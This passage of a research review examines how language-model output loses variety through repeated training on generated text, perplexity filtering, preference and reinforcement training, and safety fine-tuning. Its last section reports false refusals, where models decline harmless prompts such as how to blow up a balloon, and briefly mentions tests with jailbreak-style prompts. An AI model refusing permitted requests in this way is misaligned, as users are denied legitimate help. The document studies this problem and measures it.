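The table gives scores for human text, then the first model's output, then the sixth's. The distinct trigrams column gives the percentage of three-word sequences that are distinct. The other two columns measure how much texts differ in grammatical structure and in meaning.

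| Task | Distinct trigrams | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Wording became less varied on every task, while variety of meaning hardly changed. Guo and colleagues found that the texts stayed diverse in content but became less coherent. Incoherence wouldn't lower a score that measures differences in meaning.

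They conclude that variety falls most in creative tasks. Grammatical variety did fall most in stories, but stories lost only 13% of their distinct trigrams between the first and sixth models, compared with 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. Sampling settings may explain the smaller loss. For news summaries, the model could choose only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 10%, so it nearly always wrote the single most likely one. For stories, the limit was 90%.

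Guo and colleagues ran two further tests on the story task. In one, they used a classifier trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable English to remove the lowest-scoring 20% of each round's output, and diversity fell much faster. They attribute this to a general tendency of quality filters to favour common, less inventive text, though this filter did not use perplexity. In the other, they added new human stories each round, apparently about a fifth of the training data, and this barely slowed the decline. Keeping 10% of the original data had worked much better for Shumailov and colleagues, but they measured test perplexity, not diversity.

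### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, generated text replaces most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that training sets usually grow instead. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They had each model generate as many tokens as the original collection held, then either replaced the previous dataset with the new text or added the new text to it.

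Error on test text rose from round to round when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the new data was added to it. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly. The "real" data was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data rather than the value of human writing.

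They also prove a result for a much simpler model that fits a linear relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replaces the previous round's, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, round i makes up only 1/i of the pool and adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, the noise is independent, there is enough data to fit the model, the original data stays in the pool, and nobody filters the outputs.

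The last assumption matters a great deal for low-perplexity selection. In the bell curve example, if the developer keeps all earlier data but adds only the most likely half of each new batch, with every addition as large as the original dataset, the standard deviation falls to 0.76 after one round, 0.37 after ten and 0.14 after 100. It keeps falling even though nothing is discarded, because the original data makes up a smaller share of the pool each time. A fixed share of fresh data prevents this.

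Models can also lose rare detail even when their error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved the main kinds of variation, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

### When people choose the outputs

People often pick out the generated material that ends up in later training data. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four versions of a picture, and the JourneyDB dataset includes only those that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this kind of loop. In their model, a person sees K outputs and picks output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is a score for how much people like it. The next model trains on the picks. When K is large, its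 probability for x is

new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / average of e^r

The average score rises every round until only the highest-scoring outputs remain, and outputs that people like slightly less disappear, however good they are. Outputs tied for the top score keep their relative proportions, so the loop can end with more than one answer.

Perplexity can replace the human judge. If r is the negative logarithm of an answer's perplexity under a fixed scoring model, e^r is 1 divided by the perplexity. Each round then doubles the share of an answer with a perplexity of 2 relative to one with a perplexity of 4. If the two start equally common, the first makes up 97% of their combined share after five rounds.

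Ferbach and colleagues assume that the scores have an upper limit and stay the same from round to round, that the first model can already produce outputs at or near that limit, and that each model learns its training distribution perfectly. Under the last assumption, including real data in every round guarantees rare outputs a minimum frequency. If half of each round's data is real, every kind of output keeps at least half its original frequency, whichever outputs people pick.

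Experiments with images show the same pattern. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model trained on ten classes of picture produced more and more aeroplanes, the class simulated users preferred. Adding real data brought its output closer to the real distribution, but a small amount wasn't enough when someone curated the data maliciously.

### Filtering by perplexity over several rounds

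Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, tested the opposite of low-perplexity selection. They put four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, through ten rounds of generation and training. In each round, a model continued passages from Wikipedia, BBC news and scientific abstracts, then trained on 1,000 documents. When Llama 2 7B trained only on documents it had completed itself, the variety of words in its output fell by about 7.5% and its accuracy at choosing sensible continuations fell by about 23%.

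The researchers then trained each model on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity from a pool of human and generated text. The models' output stayed about as varied as when they trained on human text. But nearly all the documents the filter chose were human-written, so the benefit may come from the human text rather than from high perplexity itself. The filter is still useful for finding human text when documents aren't labelled as human or generated.

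Gambetta and colleagues tested the effect of low perplexity more directly. They sorted 10,000 human-written and 10,000 generated documents by perplexity, divided each set into ten equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama 2 on each group. Models trained on lower-perplexity groups made predictions that were more concentrated on a few tokens, even when all the documents were human-written. The test covered only one round of training and measured how concentrated the next-token predictions were; it did not compare finished texts.

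Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, removed human text from the loop. Over six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 80 long documents, and half of them became training data for the next round. One chain of models trained on a random half. Another trained on the half with the highest token entropy, a measure closely related to perplexity. A third used a score based only on how soon each document repeats itself:

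score = n × log₂ n / (sum of match lengths)

Here n is the number of words, and the match length at each position is the length of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't already appeared. Repetitive text has long matches and a low score. The table compares each filtered chain's final output with the random chain's.

| Training documents | Distinct trigrams | Vocabulary | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
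| Highest token entropy | +7% | +4% | −3% |
| Least repetitive by match length | +42% | +30% | −19% |

None of the differences in the first row was statistically significant. After one round of training, the model was about equally certain of everything it wrote. The standard deviation of the documents' entropy scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13, so choosing the documents with the highest scores was almost like choosing at random. Low-perplexity selection also depends on differences between documents, so it might lose its effect too, but Mitchell didn't test it.

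The significance tests compare documents from one chain per rule, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. A smaller Llama model gave the same overall pattern.

Scores on the MMLU knowledge test and GSM8K maths problems did not reveal the loss. After six rounds, all three chains scored 67.6% on MMLU and about 71% on GSM8K, with no significant decline from the original model. Over the same rounds, the randomly filtered chain became so repetitive that its match-length score fell to 0.79, which means that a phrase in a 1,500-word text typically had to run to about 13 words before it was new. HellaSwag scores did fall, from 72.9% to about 65% in all three chains.

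Neither Gambetta and colleagues nor Mitchell kept the lowest-perplexity text for several rounds and measured how diverse the result was. The prediction that repeating this selection would cause quick collapse is therefore based on the mathematics, the one-round test and the harm that Guo and colleagues found from a different quality filter.

### Which loops resemble real training

Replacing all the data each round is a poor model of pretraining. As Gerstgrasser and colleagues note, Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, presumably as both human and generated text accumulated. Replacement is closer to what happens when a developer repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its latest answers. Wu and colleagues studied a single round of such fine-tuning.

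Accumulation without filtering isn't realistic either, because developers filter web text and usually choose among generated answers. Combining growing data with selection is closer to what developers do, and in the bell-curve example it slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Real filters also select for qualities other than likelihood, such as correctness, and few developers run ten rounds with the same selection rule.

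The share of human text needed to prevent a decline in performance is uncertain. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) trained GPT-2 for nine generations on equal amounts of human and generated text, and the model's performance still declined. Giving more weight to text that a detector judged to be human appeared to prevent the decline.

Developers also rarely rely on one model for all their generated text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama models fine-tuned on text from several models predicted human writing better than those fine-tuned on text from one, and kept a more varied vocabulary. The experiment covered only one round of training, and the advantage might shrink over many rounds if the source models also train on each other's output.

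## Preference and reward training: better scores and fewer distinct answers

In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, people's choices narrowed the output of later models. Developers use such choices more directly in preference training, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they chose. If raters tend to choose predictable text, this training will have some of the same effect as a low-perplexity filter, even though nobody filters the data by perplexity.

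### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. To explain it, they cite psychological research suggesting that people like things more after repeated exposure and find statements more truthful when they are easy to process.

Their main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for an answer's correctness and its overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability under a base model, meaning a pretrained model before any fine-tuning. That average is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the test shows whether raters favour low-perplexity answers. They fitted the formula

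P(first answer rated more helpful) = σ(α × difference in average log-probability)

where σ converts any number into a probability and α is the strength of the bias. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. At 0.57, an answer with a perplexity of 2 beats an equally correct answer with a perplexity of 4 about 60% of the time. The estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

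They also checked four other preference datasets against five smaller base models. The preferred answer was more probable in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the two answers could differ in correctness and because GPT-4, not people, judged one of the datasets.

Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers aren't necessarily equally useful. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, so the test can't show whether raters are rewarding clarity or familiarity.

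### How training sharpens a small bias

Preference training typically rewards answers that raters would like and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In the standard form, it maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answer probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p₀(y) and the answer earns the reward r(y), the best possible new model gives it a probability

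p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Now suppose the reward is the answer's true quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α × log p₀(y). The exponential turns the bonus into a power of p₀, so

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so training raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to sum to 1. The table shows the effect on three such answers.

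| | Common answer | Less common | Rare | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, or no bias | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits |
| α = β | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 bits |
| α = 2β | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.54 bits |

The bias makes training favour the more familiar of two equally good answers, whose proportions would otherwise stay the same. The rare answer can become less likely relative to the common one even if it is better. To keep its original odds against the common answer, it would have to be better by α × ln 6, or about 1.8α.

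The measured values of α don't fit directly into this derivation. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer test used the average per token. If 0.57 applied to whole answers, raters would choose the likelier of two 200-token answers with perplexities of 2 and 4 practically every time, when the measured figure is about 60%. With the per-token average, the formula becomes

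p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × PPL(y)^(−α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

When α = β, training divides each answer's starting probability by its perplexity, which is the same weighting as one round of the perplexity-based selection in the previous section. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, the probability of an answer with a perplexity of 2 rises 52-fold relative to one with a perplexity of 4. In both cases, training should shift the model towards unsurprising text, but the size of the shift depends on β and on how close training gets to the theoretical optimum. Zhang, Yu and colleagues didn't train models with and without the bias to measure how much of the narrowing it causes.

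### Variety lost at each training stage

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how varied a model's stories are before and after each stage of fine-tuning. They used 53 Reddit writing prompts, each with 50 stories by people, from a dataset compiled before language models were widely used. Five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote 50 stories for each prompt. Because base models often fail to write a story when asked, every generated story started from the first 20 tokens of a human one.

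One of their measures, the Vendi Score, works like a count of distinct texts. The researchers compare every pair of stories, put the similarities in a table and divide it by the number of stories. From the eigenvalues λ of that table, which describe how its variation is spread over independent directions, they compute

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ × log λ)

The diversity score ranges from 1, for 50 identical stories, to 50, for 50 stories with nothing in common. All five fine-tuned models scored significantly lower than their base versions in both wording and meaning. Using the chat format, which adds special markers for the user's and the model's turns, generally lowered diversity further.

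Two other measures of the models' stories are precision, the share of generated stories that fall within the range of the human ones, and recall, the share of human stories that fall within the range of the generated ones. Fine-tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so the models wrote believable stories more reliably but covered less of what people write. Scoring each story only for plausibility would have shown the improvement but missed the loss of coverage.

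The two OLMo models come with saved versions from each training stage, so Peeperkorn and colleagues could see which stages reduced variety. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it somewhat. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, reduced recall much more. A final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made little further difference.

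Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Tulu 3 70B to continue poems and found a different balance. They defined diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between embeddings of whole poems.

| Stage | Diversity | Change from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | −54% |
| After DPO | 10.8% | −48% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the larger loss in points, though each stage removed about half of the remaining variety. These results may differ from the OLMo results because the human story openings gave every model some variety to start with, or because the models and measures were different. Raters are unlikely to explain all of the loss, since so much variety disappears before preference training begins.

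Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more or less varied than the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases. A base model's extra variety can include rambling and incoherent text, so losing some of it is desirable. Losing such text could explain the rise in precision, but not the fall in recall, which counts stories that people actually wrote.

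### Similarity between different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who gets a stock answer from one chatbot can get a different one from another. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They then compared the answers' embeddings to measure similarity, with unrelated answers scoring about 0.1 and identical ones scoring 1.

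Among the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave exactly the same one. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases.

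Part of the gap between these figures and the 0.1 for unrelated answers arises because answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated how much similarity that alone produces. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they compared only pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. To identify different ideas, they had a language model label each answer's main idea and, as a second method, grouped the embeddings into clusters.

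| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | – | 61% |

The last row comes from a sampling method intended to increase variety, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that the default method gives a figure at least as high. Pairs from the original study are therefore two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. Some real convergence remains, but much of the measured similarity arises because the answers address the same question. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* says that its comparison with unrelated answers only illustrates the scale.

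Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. The study described two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Fifteen newer models used the river in 80.5% of their answers. So the description of two groups was wrong, and the answers were in one sense even more concentrated than it implied. The other metaphors were each rare, and many came from a few models that answered with a list of options.

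Nobody knows how often people would give the same answer. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might use it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers for comparison, but excluded the set because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

Different models may be alike for reasons other than preference training. Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause, but suggest it could be shared pretraining data, alignment methods, memorisation or training on other models' output.

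They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models, language models acting as judges, and perplexity. All three kinds of score followed the human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. This would be expected if automatic scores separate answers that people consider about equally good, which could lead training to favour one of them. But limiting the comparison to similar answers also removes most of the variation in quality, which lowers a correlation even when the scores are no less accurate.

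### Getting the variety back

Much of the lost variety seems to remain in the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose recovering it with a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. They reason that a narrowed model still gives its single most likely reply to any prompt, but the most likely reply to this prompt is a varied set.

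In creative writing, the method raised measured diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. On the Tulu 3 model after DPO, it produced a diversity of about 30%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary prompting and 45.4% for the base model. People also rated pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
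|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all the benefit, while poems and stories gained more from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also questions whether the probabilities are necessary. On simple questions with many valid answers, a prompt that asked GPT-4o for all possible answers reached 92.8% coverage within 100 answers, against 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. However, one prompt put the instruction in the system message and the other put it in the user's message. When both used the system message, asking for probabilities was slightly better for each model.

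Less varied generated questions can also lower the accuracy of models trained on them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three smaller models on the questions, with solutions from another model. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions requested in lists and to 36.1% with questions from verbalized sampling.

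Rewording the prompt helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for originality, for example by casting the model as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers whose idea the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective prompts. The number of distinct ideas, counted with less weight on rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the rise wasn't statistically significant.

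Another method averages the log-probabilities of the fine-tuned model and its base version at each token, considering only tokens the fine-tuned model finds reasonably likely. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that this made stories for the same prompt more varied for four of the five models, with no loss of precision. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least variety to begin with.

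All these methods have drawbacks. Asking for several answers takes more time and computing, and smaller models sometimes give worse answers to this more complicated request. Running a base model alongside the fine-tuned one requires access to both. Someone also has to know that the usual answer may be too narrow, though a company could put the request for several answers in its own system message.

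Developers can intervene in training instead. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps high-quality but rare responses when selecting preference data, and other methods that reward novelty or give unusual answers more weight. These methods favour rare answers as long as they are good, whereas low-perplexity selection favours predictable ones.

### One attempt and many attempts

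Developers use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to improve a model's reasoning. For each solution the model writes, a program checks the final answer or runs the code, then gives a reward of 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The argument about typicality bias doesn't apply here, because there are no raters and the reward doesn't depend on how familiar the text is.

To find out whether this training narrows what a model can solve, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

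1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A solves each of ten problems 20% of the time, while model B solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 16 | 97% | 60% |

Model B scores far higher on an ordinary benchmark, which gives each model one attempt. With five attempts, model A overtakes it. With 16, model A solves nearly every problem, while model B never solves more than 60%, however many attempts it gets. A higher score can therefore hide a complete loss of ability on some problems, as averages over tasks can in pretraining.

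In practice nobody knows p. Researchers usually draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four attempts and one success, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### Reinforcement learning and the range of solvable problems

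*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models consistently solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one within 128 attempts.

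In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Like model B above, a 7-billion-parameter model tested on Minerva solved more problems nearly every time after training, but there were also more that it never solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the original models' success. The answers to AIME, a competition used in these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems the original model had solved, which it got right less than 5% of the time. Leaving aside one unclear case, five of the six had at least one valid solution. Luck is less likely to explain the programming results, where the original models also scored higher with enough attempts, because a program that passes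 a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

The loss may arise because training seldom rewards correct solutions that the model rarely produces. Yue and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight are wrong, in which case no correct solution is rewarded. Training on easier problems also changes the model and can make the rare solution even less likely. Drawing 32 solutions lowers the chance that all are wrong to 72%. This improved pass@k slightly in their test, but the original model still scored higher at large k.

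Six training algorithms gave similar results. On held-out problems like those used in training, every trained model's accuracy on one attempt remained more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the original's helped a little, but the original still solved more problems. Excessive certainty about each token therefore doesn't fully explain the loss.

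When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, accuracy on one attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should, in theory, protect variety. When every correct solution earns the same reward, the formula above keeps their relative proportions, whereas without the penalty a model can earn the maximum reward by always writing the same correct solution. But the theory assumes that training reaches the best possible model, which real training evidently doesn't.

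The order of training stages may also matter. Reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems that models could solve in these tests but barely changed the variety of the OLMo models' stories. DPO had already reduced that variety, and rewards for checkable answers put little pressure on how a model writes fiction. A developer who tested only stories would have missed the effect on reasoning.

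### What perplexity says about the trained model's solutions

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to investigate where the trained model's solutions came from. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version, then computed the perplexity of all of them under the original model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the original model's range. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes the model repeat reasoning it already tended to produce.

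If that is right, training on rewards acts somewhat like low-perplexity selection, although the program checks only whether an answer is correct. High-probability solutions appear more often in the samples, so they have more chances to earn a reward. This would also fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on answers from a version of it trained with reinforcement learning causes little forgetting.

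But two problems are a very small sample, and low perplexity doesn't prove that the original model could have found a solution by itself. Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens, so a solution that is mostly routine algebra can have low perplexity even if the original model would almost never have produced the crucial step. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token of probability 1.

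Comparing which problems each model solved gives better evidence. On AIME, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, given enough attempts.

By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on long solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So training on less familiar answers can add abilities that a model's own samples don't provide. It can also damage existing skills, as training on GPT-4o's reasoning did in the earlier forgetting experiments. A developer who selects only answers to which the model assigns high probability may avoid that damage but lose the chance to add new abilities.

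### Whether longer training changes the result

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much more training could take a model past its starting point. ProRL (2025) uses longer training to argue that it can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

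A curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, might help with the shortage of rewards. If a model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, eight samples include a correct solution less than 1% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 34%, so training has a correct solution to reinforce more often. Longer training also gives rare successes more chances to occur, but it can make them less likely by continuing to reinforce common solutions.

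The two sides may also mean different things by a new ability. Suppose the original model fails a problem 1,024 times and the trained model then solves it. The original's true success rate could still have been as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing every time. In that case, training would have made a very rare solution common rather than created a new one. Whether a solution was rare or absent matters little to someone who needs an answer on the first attempt. It matters more for problems that training made harder, because a solution that used to appear once in a few hundred attempts may no longer appear at all, and the score for a single attempt will hardly change.

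## Stock refusals in safety training

Safety training teaches a model to answer many harmful requests in much the same way. Developers fine-tune the model on such requests paired with refusals or other safe answers, usually mixed with ordinary instructions. If most of the safe answers open with the same apology, the model may learn a templated response and give it to the wrong prompts. Declining a harmless request, for example by apologising when someone asks how to blow up a balloon, is called a *false refusal*.

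In one 2026 experiment, safety answers had unusually low perplexity, but in another, stock refusals had very high perplexity. The experiments used different scoring models, which probably explains the apparent conflict.

### Less varied answers in safety data

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, compared three public safety datasets with a control set of general instructions, using about 100,000 examples from each. They measured the answers separately from the prompts because fine-tuning computes error only on the answers.

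| Measure | WildJailbreak | WildGuardMix | Tulu 3 safety data | General data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Distinct three-word sequences | 40.8% | 54.1% | 31.2% | 71.6% |
| Different tokens in a 50-token stretch | 34 | 32 | 33 | 38 |

The average for the three safety datasets is about 10%, half the figure for general data. The paper's introduction gives the average as 4.8%, but that is the figure for WildJailbreak alone.

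Of the three safety datasets, WildJailbreak has the fewest distinct two-word sequences but the most varied 50-token stretches, so its repetition is probably more between answers than within them. A stock sentence would produce this pattern because it repeats little within itself but appears in thousands of answers. In the Tulu 3 safety data, "I'm sorry" was among the most common three-token sequences.

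The mix of languages may explain part of the gap between the safety and general data. The most common sequences in the general data include Spanish phrases such as "sin embargo" and "por ejemplo", while those listed for the safety data are all English. Mixing languages increases the number of distinct sequences even if the answers in each language are repetitive.

Liu and colleagues also computed the perplexity of the answers under models from the Tulu 3 family. Safety answers had lower perplexity on average than general ones, which the researchers attribute to memorised refusal templates. The safety scores also varied more and had a heavier tail, with some answers scoring very high. Selecting low-perplexity data with these models would tend to keep the common refusals and drop the unusual safety answers.

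### More safety data and more false refusals

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on data mixtures with different shares of safety examples. They measured false refusals on XSTest, whose harmless prompts are worded like harmful ones.

| Share of safety data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
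| False refusals | 63% | 74% | 79% | 81% | 84% | 86% | 82% | 81% | 85% | 92% | 97% |

False refusals generally rose with the share of safety data, though they dropped as that share rose from 50% to 70%. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetitive wording, because each added safety example replaced a general one. At 100%, the training set contained no ordinary instructions, so a model could learn to refuse almost everything even if every refusal were worded differently.

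The 63% rate with no safety data is also hard to explain, because a model that had never trained on refusals would be unlikely to decline that many harmless prompts. The starting model may already have had some safety training, or the measure may include more than refusals. Liu and colleagues define the measure as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", which is not the usual definition of a false refusal rate. Elsewhere in the paper, a model of the same size trained on the full Tulu 3 mixture, about a tenth of which is safety data, has an XSTest score that implies 49% false refusals.

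Their proposed remedy leaves the training data unchanged. It adds a term to the training error based on how the model's internal activations vary:

added term = −(variance along the k main directions) / (total variance)

With this term, the 1-billion-parameter model's XSTest score rose from 51% to 86%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 56% to 89%. Repetitive safety data therefore doesn't make frequent false refusals inevitable. It is unclear why the method works, because the paper describes it both as penalising and as encouraging the concentration of variance, though the printed formula encourages it.

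### The same amount of safety data with different answers

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the structure of the answers to the harmful requests. They split each of these answers into a stock refusal and an explanation of the harm, then removed or moved one of the parts.

The table shows how often two of the models complied with XSTest's harmless prompts and the harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct set. Partial or overly cautious answers to harmless prompts didn't count as compliance.

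| Safety answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Mistral 7B, harmless | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Mistral 7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Explanation, then refusal | 60% | 60% | 4% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

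Removing the stock refusal raised Llama's compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 71%. Kim and Kim argue that when refusals of many harmful prompts share one opening, a model learns to associate that opening with surface features such as the phrase "blow up", whereas an explanation has to reflect what the person is asking for. In support of this, compliance fell to 66% for Llama and 69% for Mistral when the explanations referred only to "such a request" or similar instead of naming the requested act.

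Repetition can't be the only cause of the false refusals. A bare refusal is the most repetitive of these answers, yet adding an explanation after it produced more false refusals on XSTest for both models. The refusal's position also matters, since moving it to the end of the answer raised Llama's compliance by 21 points with almost the same words.

The improvement on harmless prompts came with a small loss of safety on MaliciousInstruct. On four tests with prompts designed to get around safety training, models trained only on explanations did about as well as those trained on both refusals and explanations. Their average rates of harmful compliance were 20% for Llama and 15% for Mistral, compared with 21% and 16% for models trained on both. Training on refusals alone gave the worst results, at 25% and 27%.

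### One refusal, ten refusals and ten styles

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, varied the wording more gradually. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on ordinary instructions, then on one of four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts:

- one fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that";
- a random choice from ten similar sentences;
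- safe answers written by another model, Qwen3-8B;
- those answers rewritten in ten styles, from technical to poetic.

The models became safer when trained on more varied answers. In a second stage, the researchers trained each model either on harmful answers or on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. Models first trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when compared at the same level of safety. This happened with both kinds of second-stage data and in both models.

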